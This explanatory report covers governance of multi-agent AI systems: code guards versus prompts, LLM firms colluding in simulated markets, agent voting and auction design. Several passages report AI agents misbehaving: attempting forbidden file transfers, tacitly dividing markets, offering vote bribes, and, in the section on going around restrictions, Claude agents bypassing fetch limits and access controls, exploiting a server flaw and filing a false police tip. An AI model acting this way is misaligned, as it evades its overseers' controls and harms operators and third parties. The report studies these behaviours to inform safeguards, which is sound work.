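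The firm could add an exception that sends urgent orders to someone on call. It would then need to define "urgent" and check that orders meet the definition, since an agent allowed to label its own orders could mark too many as urgent. In keeping with the idea of a minimal law, the firm could also look for rules to remove. If the approver has never refused an order for printer paper, the firm could exempt printer paper from approval and give the approver more time for other orders.

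The guard is brittle, but it is easy to test. Ordinary code returns the same verdict every time it is given the same order and the same records, so the firm can test the guard on thousands of invented orders before it lets an agent spend anything.

### Written rules and guards in the POLIS experiments

Abdullah X's *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (August 2026) compared prompts with guards in 5,280 simulated episodes. It is the first paper from POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents. In its main study, a planning agent at one organisation, Alpha, held a restricted file and needed a specialist to work on it. Alpha had one specialist, and a second organisation, Beta, had a more attractive one. The file could go to Beta only with approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised removal of its sensitive content.

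The study varied the temptation to break this rule. Using the outside specialist always earned 10 points, while staying inside earned 10, 8, 5 or 2. Getting approval for the outside specialist earned 9. Six fields of work, four levels of temptation and four types of scenario made 96 cases. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) completed all of them under each of six conditions, for 384 episodes per condition. Ordinary code determined whether an action took effect and whether it broke the rule.

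| Condition | Episodes with a violation, out of 384 | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 332 |
| Brief prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Constitutional prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt that also showed the original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard consulting changeable records | 22 | 358 |
| Guard consulting the original authority | 0 | 367 |

With no institution, violations rose from zero at the lowest level of temptation to 20.8 percent at the highest. The constitutional prompt was only a paragraph long, but it addressed the temptation directly, stating that an outside specialist's greater skill or value does not justify sending the file. It also instructed the agent to use an internal route if there was one, and otherwise to request approval or use authorised sanitisation. The weaker guard failed only in scenarios where the record it consulted could diverge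 from the original restriction.

There were no violations under either the constitutional prompt or the stronger guard. Under the constitutional prompt, the agents never attempted a forbidden action. Under the stronger guard, they attempted a forbidden action in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked it every time. Control then returned to the agent, which completed the task safely in 44 of those episodes.

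The final count alone doesn't show this difference. Because prevention depends on the model, a new model or a reworded task could bring the attempts back. Containment depends on the guard and its records, and nothing would stop those 51 attempts if the guard went down. No condition combined the full constitution with a guard, although a firm could easily use both.

Abdullah X tested rewording separately, with three equivalent versions of each case. The violation rate rose to 1.7 percent under the constitution and stayed at zero under the stronger guard. Outcomes were consistent across the three versions in 63.5 percent of cases without any rule, 95.8 percent under the constitution and 100 percent under the stronger guard. Abdullah X then tested three more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the cases with the most conflict. They broke the rule in 40.3 percent of episodes with no institution,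 and never under the constitution or the stronger guard.

The experiment tested rules for one decision-maker in a group. A single planning model made all the decisions, and the task ended as soon as it delegated the file to a suitable specialist, so no second model ever acted. The results also cannot show whether prompts or code work better, because the agents received different information under each condition, as Abdullah X acknowledges. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent, which could mean ten violations a day in a firm that places 1,000 orders daily.

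A smaller POLIS experiment did have several agents acting at once. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the system cut any request above 30 units to 30. Agents that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 512 requests when they could not see this limit, and in 23 of 512 when they could. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed brought the number to zero. The effect is small, but it suggests that a purchasing firm that tells its agents about the 5,000-dollar limit should also tell them it is not a target.

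### A written ban on collusion in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested a written rule in their January 2026 market study, with a much less encouraging result. The two firms could each make two products, and the price fell as their total output rose. The agents running the firms could not message each other, but they saw prices, quantities and profits from up to 30 past rounds and kept notes on their own strategy.

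Firms in such a market can collude by each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. Learning programs have similarly kept prices high in pricing games without communicating. The study measured this behaviour by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. An even split between two firms gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.68, and a monopoly gives 1. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both.

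Some specialisation occurs without collusion, because a firm that can make one product more cheaply will make more of it. The study therefore compared both measures with their values at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. An excess of 0.5 means a value 50 percent above the equilibrium value. The study used the two measures together to assign each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

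The study compared three forms of governance. One group of firms had no rules against collusion. Another received a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, with a warning that someone might monitor their decisions. The remaining firms operated under a governance graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted change of status. A firm could move from active to warned, fined and suspended, and could work its way back to active.

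A program with fixed thresholds checked the market's public results for signs of collusion, and a second program applied sanctions, making only the changes that the graph allowed. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Every round, each firm read a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. The system altered a firm's production decision only when it had suspended the firm, so it relied mainly on enforcement, with regimentation as a last resort.

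The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings used the same model for both firms, and three used different models. Each form of governance had 90 runs.

| Measure | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
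| Mean excess specialisation (the more specialised firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and its effect varied by model. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. The governance graph had the lowest mean tier in all six pairings.

The graph achieved this through frequent punishment. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action. Punishment did not always work quickly. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm faced a penalty of all its profits in round 25 and had made no progress towards recovery. Nearly a quarter of the 90 runs still reached tier 3 or 4.

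The size of the improvement should be treated with caution. The designers had tuned the graph's settings in earlier runs, although they fixed them before the final comparison. The graph also penalised high concentration and specialisation, the same measures that determined the collusion tier, so firms could improve their score by spreading their output without competing harder. The notices included advice to diversify. Firms under the written ban got no such feedback, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the fines and the advice. Total profits fell by 16 percent compared with no governance, but the fines came out of profits, so the fall doesn't prove that customers paid less.

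### Why one written rule held and the other did not

The market agents had a stronger incentive to break the rules. A POLIS agent could follow the rules by getting approval and still earn 9 points instead of 10, whereas the market agents had no approved way to obtain the profits of collusion. Both the ban and their main instructions also included an order to maximise their own profit, which made collusion attractive.

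Repetition may have weakened the ban's effect. A POLIS episode lasted at most six actions, while the market agents played many rounds with a record of what had earned the most. Their instructions also encouraged them to explore strategies and settle on the most profitable. An agent could move towards one product in small steps, none of which looked like breaking a rule.

The rules also differed in how specific they were. A POLIS agent could check its next action against the rule, because sending a restricted file to Beta is a single, recognisable act. Dividing a market is a pattern that two firms produce together over time. The ban didn't specify how much specialisation was too much, and a firm with lower costs for one product had a legitimate reason to favour it. The governance graph set thresholds and notified firms when they crossed them.

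The evidence is best for specificity, because POLIS varied the wording while keeping the tasks and models the same. There were 27 violations with the brief prompt and none with the constitutional prompt. More information did not always help, since there were seven violations with the detailed prompt that also showed the original permission. POLIS also varied temptation, and there were no violations with the constitutional prompt at any level, but the approved route worth 9 points was always available. Neither study varied repetition, and the two used different models, so a proper answer would need an experiment that changes one of these factors at a time.

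The purchasing firm's 5,000-dollar limit resembles the POLIS rule because it concerns an act that an agent can recognise and that has an approved alternative. A rule against favouring one supplier resembles the ban on dividing the market, and the firm should not expect agents to follow it just because it is in the prompt. The firm could set a threshold, such as 40 percent of monthly spending with any one supplier, and have a program check the payment records.

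### Going around a restriction

Both experiments gave agents a short list of possible actions, but an agent on the open web has far more. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites and servers that Anthropic had not intended. When these agents met a restriction, they looked for another route instead of stopping. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.

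On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the homicide. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Allowing only listed acts would close the gaps left by a list of forbidden ones, but it would also block harmless acts that nobody thought to include.

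Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. The report shows that agents can behave this way, but not how often they do. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed, and the review is still under way.

Anthropic responded with regimentation, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, Rijo writes, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the next workaround may look different.

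Workarounds also make it harder to decide what to do after blocking an action. Returning control to the agent worked well in POLIS, where the agent had few other options, but a purchasing agent with a web browser might respond to a refused order by trying the supplier's own website. The firm could still return control after the first refusal to let the agent look for a cheaper quote. After a second refusal on the same request, it could suspend the agent's access to suppliers and send the log to a human.

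## Democratic governance, with decisions by vote

The purchasing firm could let its agents vote on some of its rules, such as how many quotes to collect before placing an order, and on everyday questions, such as whether a laptop meets an employee's specification. The two kinds of vote need different tests. Someone can check the laptop against the specification, so the firm can measure how often the group gets such questions right. A rule has no correct answer, so an operator can judge it only by what happens once it is in force. It takes effect because enough agents voted for it, but it also binds those that voted against it and has to be enforced.

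### Setting up a vote

Agents can vote only on options that someone has proposed. If they are voting on an answer to a question, each agent can propose its own. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), having every agent draft an answer before reading the others' improved performance by up to 3.3 percent. Letting any agent propose rules could fill the ballot with trivia, so *AgentCity*, the design for an economy of agents with different owners, requires at least five sponsors for each proposal.

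The right to vote needs limits too, because an owner could easily copy an agent and win by running more copies. AgentCity gives every agent one vote, whatever its wealth or reputation, but requires each agent to pay a deposit when it registers, which makes extra voters expensive. The result counts only if 60 percent of the agents take part.

The number of votes needed for approval sets the balance between approving bad orders and rejecting good ones. Suppose five agents vote on each order. Each agent approves 80 percent of good orders and 25 percent of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

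| Approvals needed | Good orders that pass | Bad orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 94% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 (supermajority) | 74% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 33% | 0.1% |

The best voting threshold depends on how much harm would come from wrongly approving a proposal and from wrongly rejecting it. A payment that nobody can reverse justifies a strict threshold, and an order for printer paper a loose one. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this with 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Choosing a threshold to suit the harm from each error, instead of always using a majority, reduced the total loss from errors by about 13 percent. Also allowing for errors that the models shared increased the reduction to about 16 percent.

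With three or more options, a simple count of first choices can pick the one that most voters like least. Suppose the twelve purchasing agents are choosing a supplier. Five rank the candidates A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A. If each agent votes only for its favourite, A wins with five votes, although seven of the twelve agents rank it last. Copeland's method, which AgentCity uses, compares the options in pairs. B beats A by seven to five and C by nine to three, so B wins. Ranked ballots still leave room for tactical voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every deterministic voting rule for three or more options does, unless one voter dictates the result.

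Approval voting lets an agent vote for as many options as it likes. In tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, it failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases, because the agents often voted for everything. A designer can also weight votes by each agent's stated confidence. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one experiment in which weighting votes by confidence scores corrected for over- or underconfidence worked slightly better than using the raw scores or counting votes equally.

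Some matters should not be put to a vote. The purchasing firm would not want its agents to vote away the 5,000-dollar limit, the activity log or the operator's power to stop them. The voting threshold needs the same protection, because a simple majority could otherwise repeal a supermajority requirement. In AgentCity, only humans can change the basic rules and the voting procedure. By contrast, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents could vote to delete one another. An agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, according to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that built the town.

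### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting on answers goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out the conditions of his jury theorem: an odd number of voters choose between two options; each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right; and nothing, not even another voter, influences a voter's choice. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches one as the group grows.

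With seven voters, the majority is right when at least four of them are. If each is right with probability *p*, this happens with probability

*P* = 35*p*⁴(1 − *p*)³ + 21*p*⁵(1 − *p*)² + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷.

The terms cover four, five, six and seven correct voters, and the numbers 35, 21 and 7 count the possible combinations of voters. The majority is right about 87 percent of the time at *p* = 0.7 but only about 29 percent at *p* = 0.4, so when voters are poor judges, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter.

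With more than two options, a group can choose correctly even if each voter is right less than half the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) show in *Debate or Vote* that the correct answer only has to be the one each voter is most likely to pick. If each voter picks it 40 percent of the time and each of three wrong answers 20 percent of the time, a large enough group will usually choose correctly.

The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. If seven independent voters are each right 70 percent of the time and split four to three, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single voter. A formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives about 93 percent for a five-to-two majority and 99.7 percent for a unanimous vote. The purchasing firm could therefore send decisions with narrow margins to a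 human.

All these figures assume that the voters judge independently. Suppose instead that all seven copy a single judgement half the time and judge separately otherwise. The majority is then right in 70 percent of the cases where they copy and 87 percent of the cases where they judge separately, or about 79 percent overall. Adding voters helps only when they judge separately, so even a group of thousands could not do better than 85 percent overall.

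### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice without consulting one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started at the same moment to build a game together. Eighteen gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models, but still less than people in the same situation.

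The jury theorem depends on whether agents share errors, and a shared taste in names does not prove that they do. Li and Hai measured this directly by running one model several times on the same yes-or-no question. Its errors were almost perfectly correlated, with a median of 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly more accurate than a single run. Between open-weight models (those anyone can download) from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. By their formula, if each voter is right 70 percent of the time and errors have that correlation, the majority of an unlimited number of voters would be right only about 75 percent of the time.

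Mixing models therefore helps less than the theorem predicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote counts weak and strong models equally, so it can be less accurate than its best member. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers, and its best jury of three beat the best individual judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

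Copies of one model can be more useful as voters when they receive different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at city council meetings in three ways, each with different examples or context. Between 24 and 30 percent of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any single method. The purchasing firm could have one agent judge a supplier from its delivery record and another from its contract terms, rather than give seven copies the same file.

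### Voting, debate and consensus

Many systems let agents discuss a question before they decide. To separate the effects of discussion and voting, Choi and colleagues gave five copies of a model the same questions and either took a majority vote on their first answers or let the agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks.

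| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting helped here even though all five agents were copies of the same model, which seems to conflict with Li and Hai's result. The scores for individual benchmarks suggest an explanation. Voting raised Qwen's score from 81 to 99 percent on arithmetic, but only from 78.7 to 79.4 percent on medical questions. Arithmetic slips vary from run to run, so a majority vote can correct them. If a model has learned a wrong medical fact, most of its copies will probably repeat it.

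Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent treats each answer it reads as evidence and shifts towards it. Correct and wrong answers each pull agents in proportion to how common they already are, so an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them. Debate can help if good arguments persuade more than bad ones. On the medical questions, Qwen's best debate score was 81.6 percent, above the score for voting.

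Kaesberg and colleagues compared voting with consensus, in which agents keep talking until enough of them agree on one answer. With three agents running on Llama 3 8B, voting scored 54.8 percent on murder mysteries, against 28.4 percent for consensus. Voting also did better on reading comprehension, and the two methods were about equal on a third set of reasoning tasks. Consensus scored one to five percentage points higher on tests of knowledge. The voting groups had to discuss for three rounds first, while the consensus groups typically finished in one or two, so the two methods also differed in the amount of discussion. In a separate test of voting groups, however, more rounds of discussion slightly lowered accuracy.

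Whether voting or consensus works better may depend on the model. *L-MAD* (2026) tested both on legal reasoning and found that consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did better with models of about 8 billion. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or most common line of reasoning, even when it was flawed. In *SLMJury*, no debate among small judges did as well as its strongest member alone. Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, so a firm using stronger ones should run its own comparison. If every voter has seen the relevant facts, voting on first answers is the sensible starting point because it is simpler and uses fewer tokens.

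### Facts that only one voter has

Suppose four purchasing agents all know that supplier A is cheap and fast. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: A has changed its warranty, lost a certification, missed a delivery or raised its return fee. Together these facts favour supplier B, but if the agents voted before sharing them, all four would choose A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

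Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems about hiring, investment and property. In each episode, the facts that all four agents had pointed to the worse of two options, and the decisive facts were divided among them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85 percent of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, and 17 to 36 percent of the time in groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100 percent of the time, so the groups' difficulty was in combining the facts.

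Ties make the low scores look slightly worse than they are. Four agents voting at random would often split evenly, and would give the better option at least three votes only 31 percent of the time. But groups at the bottom of the range did worse than that, as the jury theorem would predict for voters whose shared evidence misleads them.

Anthropic compares the result with research on people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Someone who alone holds a fact may never mention it, or may drop it once the others seem to agree. The firm could ask each agent to list its facts before stating a preference, then show every voter the combined list. This would help only if the facts are true. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one of four sources regularly lied, and some models made much worse decisions because they trusted it. An instruction to trust a lone dissenter would help with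 a hidden profile but worsen the problem of lying sources. Requiring a source for each listed fact is safer, because other agents can then check the fact.

### Voting on rules in Emergence World

Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*), ran five versions of its simulated town for 15 days each. Each had ten agents with the same roles, tools, starting resources and written bans on acts such as theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four. Agents needed credits to restore their energy and died if their energy ran out. Any agent at the town hall could propose a rule, a new tool or a sanction. A system agent carried out proposals that 70 percent of the agents supported, so any four agents could block a proposal while all ten were alive.

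| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | High turnout, roughly 55% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (the last died within about 4 days) | 183 | A few proposals before the collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (the last died within 7 days) | 2 | No votes |

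The crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The totals come from the company's post and don't fully match the paper. For the mixed town, the post gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The post and the paper also differ on whether the Claude town or the mixed town voted more.

Every town had the same voting system, so the study cannot show whether voting helps. But the right to vote did not guarantee order. The Grok agents destroyed their society despite having a town hall, and the GPT-5-mini agents left proposals waiting without casting a vote. Crime was banned, but agents still had tools for punching, stealing and arson. Each tool carried a written warning that the act was illegal, and nothing blocked an agent that ignored it.

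Agents often tried to corrupt the votes but rarely succeeded. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers against payment and ballot records and could confirm only two trades across all five towns. In one of them, the recipient returned the payment.

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times but report only one representative run for each. They write that the overall pattern held while the numbers varied, but they don't publish the range. They also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best. Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the findings, because it is developing a layer of formal verification for language models. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Mishra, a journalist at Verdict, that language models need such a layer around them. Nitta also called the study early research. The company has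 released its prompts and logs, so others can check the analysis.

### Agreement or rubber-stamping

Only about seven of the 332 votes in the Claude town were against a proposal. Emergence AI treats approval above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping and 55 to 85 percent as healthy. It set these cut-offs itself, and the Gemini town fell within the healthy range even though its agents committed 683 crimes. A high approval rate could also mean that agents discuss proposals beforehand and put forward only those likely to pass.

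There is reason to suspect that the agents were rubber-stamping proposals. They had instructions to weigh each proposal and not simply vote for everything, and one agent's role was to provoke disagreement, yet there was almost none. Within the first day, the agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a standard for testable claims. By the second day, they had passed every proposal submitted.

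The voting procedure makes the 98 percent harder to interpret. The proposer was counted as voting in favour, so with ten agents a proposal passed automatically as soon as six others supported it, and the remaining three might never have voted. If supporters tended to reach the town hall first, some opposition went unrecorded. Keeping the ballot open until every agent has voted would remove this doubt.

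A third possibility is that the agents did judge each proposal but reached the same conclusions because they were ten copies of one model. Their agreement would then be sincere, but an operator would learn little more from it than from a single vote. The mixed town, which had four models, saw far more dissent. That fits this explanation, though its agents also had more to disagree about.

An operator could tell these possibilities apart by submitting pairs of opposite proposals, such as one to raise a tax and one to abolish it, to groups that have seen neither before. Agents that approve both are rubber-stamping. If they consistently approve one and reject the other, they are at least responding to the content. Giving the same proposals to a group that runs on other models would show how much of the agreement arises because the agents are copies of one model.

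### AgentCity, where software enforces the vote

Emergence World let agents make rules but left most crimes possible. AgentCity is a design for closing that gap. Its agents vote on how to divide up work, including budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Software turns each approved plan into a smart contract, a blockchain program that runs as written, and humans judge disputes and decide sanctions. AgentCity calls this a separation of powers because the agents that write a rule cannot also carry it out or judge violations.

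Once a proposal has enough sponsors, a system agent publishes performance data and the voters take a straw poll, so that later shifts in opinion are visible. Discussion then runs for up to three rounds, in random speaking order, after which the agents rank all the options. Software checks the winner against human-written rules and rejects it if, for example, it exceeds the budget. A second check confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved. If agents break the rules later, a panel of humans can freeze them or take money from their owners' deposits.

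The design requires a lot of trust in a few system agents, which supply the evidence, run the discussion and translate the result into a contract. The voting agents cannot replace them, and the analysis of attacks assumes that the system agents are honest.

*AgentCity* reports no results on any of this. It is a registered design, with 23 hypotheses for its main experiment and criteria for rejecting them, and it states that the experiments are still in progress. So far there have been only pilot studies with five agents. One of the two designers, Anbang Ruan, works at the NetX Foundation. In *FROM LOGIC MONOPOLY TO SOCIAL CONTRACT*, Ruan (2026) presents the same approach as part of a system with the foundation's own blockchain and token.

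The main experiment will run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four levels of governance. One hypothesis is that agents will comply more with contracts adopted by vote than with rules in prompts. The designers cite research by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, in which people were more likely to obey rules they had made themselves than identical rules from outside. But moving from prompts to contracts adds both voting and enforcement by software, so either could explain better compliance.

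Halfway through the experiment, the experimenters will add 15 hostile agents, five of them instructed to submit identical rankings. Software will look for such blocs by measuring how similar the agents' rankings are, which assumes that honest agents rank independently. Honest copies of one model may not. If 18 of 30 agents can choose the same branch name without coordinating, five can submit the same ranking, and the software could flag them for collusion.

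## Economic governance, with bids, prices and penalties

A vote counts every agent equally regardless of its stake, whereas in a market an agent can show how much it wants something by how much it offers to pay. Suppose the purchasing firm subscribes to a service that supplies up to 100 company credit reports a day, and its agents want 140. If agents get the reports free, they may use up the quota by noon, much as agents in one Anthropic experiment flooded a shared job queue. A lead agent could ration the reports, but it would first have to find out how much each purchase depends on one.

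The firm could instead charge each report to the budget of the agent that requests it, and raise the price until the agents request only 100. An agent vetting the supplier of a $4,000 machine would still pay, but one ordering printer paper would not. Each agent needs to know only the price and what the report is worth to its own task, so the firm doesn't have to tell it whether to buy one. This works only if the agents respond sensibly to prices and can't move them to suit themselves.

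### The contract net

The oldest standard method of bidding for tasks among programs did not use prices. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for a network of processors that work on one problem together. A processor with a task to hand out is the manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor. A contract goes through four steps:

1. **Announce.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
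2. **Bid.** Idle processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on the most attractive one. A bid lists the bidder's relevant capabilities.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids. It can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, or wait for the deadline and take the best.
4. **Report.** The contractor sends back interim or final results. The manager can end the contract early.

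Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Managers and sensors both influenced how they were matched, because managers looked for sensors spread across their area and each sensor bid to the nearest manager to avoid communication problems.

Moore's taxonomy classifies this as centralised control, but Smith calls it distributed, because any processor can manage one task and be a contractor for another. A contractor can divide its task and announce the parts. If a contractor fails, its manager announces the task again. If nobody bids, the manager can request immediate replies, which show whether the other processors are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. The manager can then wait or loosen the eligibility conditions.

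Bids are binding, and a processor can have several outstanding, so it may win several contracts at once and have to queue them. In the purchasing firm, an agent that won three urgent orders would delay two of them. The protocol also has no defence against bidders that exaggerate their abilities. Smith's processors had no reason to exaggerate, but agents with different owners might.

### Market-oriented programming

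*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) describes a system in which prices allocate resources among programs. The designer defines the goods, the agents that use or produce them, and how those agents bid. Each consumer starts with an endowment of goods, which serves as its budget. At prices **p**, a consumer with endowment **e** can choose any bundle **x** with **p**·**x** ≤ **p**·**e**, so the bundle costs no more than the endowment is worth.

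Wellman's system, WALRAS, runs a separate auction for each good. An agent sends the auction a curve showing how much it would buy or sell at every price, assuming that the prices of other goods stay the same. The auction finds the price at which demand equals supply and posts it. Agents may then need to revise their bids for other goods, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

A simpler method adjusts the price in proportion to the shortage:

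*p*(next) = *p*(now) + *α* × (demand − supply).

Suppose the purchasing firm starts by charging 10 cents for a credit report and sets *α* at 0.1 cents. Demand exceeds supply by 40 reports, so the next price is 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14 cents. If the agents request exactly 100 reports at that price, the price stops changing.

Once every market has settled in this way, no agent can do better without making another worse off. This rules out waste, but the outcome can still be unfair because an agent with a large budget can take most of the reports.

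Prices may never settle if the agents use goods together. If vetting a supplier takes both a credit report and a legal search, a higher price for reports also reduces demand for searches, which pushes the market for searches out of balance. The theory also assumes that agents ignore their own influence on prices. Wellman points out that a designer can program agents to behave this way even when there are only a few of them. A firm that buys from other owners' agents can't program them this way.

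### A procurement auction

Suppose the firm wants an agent to check a supplier's accounts. Three agents with different owners can do it, at costs of 40, 60 and 90 cents. In a second-price auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, the lowest bidder wins, and the firm pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the first agent wins, receives 60 cents and profits by 20 cents.

Each agent does best by bidding its true cost. Let *c* be the agent's cost and *m* the lowest rival bid. If the agent bids below *m*, it wins and receives *m* regardless of its own bid, so its profit is *m* − *c*.

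- When *c* is below *m*, winning is profitable. A bid of *c* wins, and a lower bid would win the same payment. A bid above *m* would lose the auction and the profit.
- When *c* is above *m*, winning would mean a loss. A bid of *c* avoids that, while a bid below *m* would win a task that costs more than it pays.

For example, if the agent with a cost of 60 cents bid 35, it would win, receive 40 and lose 20. An agent can follow the policy without knowing its rivals' costs.

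But the rule protects the firm only against agents that act alone. If the second agent agrees to bid 90 cents, the first agent still wins but receives 90 cents instead of 60. Its profit rises from 20 to 50 cents, so it could pay the second agent up to 30 cents for agreeing. The second agent has no reason to break the agreement, because an honest bid of 60 cents would lose anyway. The firm can limit the damage by setting a maximum price. If it can get the check done elsewhere for 70 cents, it should refuse to pay more than that.

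If the firm owned all three agents, the payment would only move between its own accounts. The auction would still help the firm find the cheapest agent, and collusion over the price would do little harm unless the winner could use its larger balance to outbid the others later.

The firm could also run a first-price auction, which pays the winner its own bid. Agents would then ask for more than their costs. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, which tests an auction with 110 language models competing for queries, notes that adjusting bids in one's own favour is wasteful only when bidders do it by different amounts. If the 40-cent agent asks for 65 cents and the 60-cent agent asks for 62, the 60-cent agent gets the task despite its higher cost.

 

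The same 2026 paper measures the waste by comparing the total value that an auction achieves with the value of a perfect allocation.

### Budgets, deposits and reputation

A budget limits how much an agent can spend. A deposit puts the owner's money at risk even if the agent disappears, while reputation puts future business at risk.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several such devices in a simulated barter market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. It could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Programs that always cheated joined in three waves, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. Each score below is the honest agents' average points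 per round, summed over 200 rounds.

| Arrangement | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out both sides of a trade if both agents agree to use it | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents drop and add trading links, with public reputation scores | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | Software warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can talk and warn one another | 1,209 |
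| Contracts | A party that fails to deliver pays the other 6 points | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay 1 point to file a case | 852 |
| Private sanctions | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

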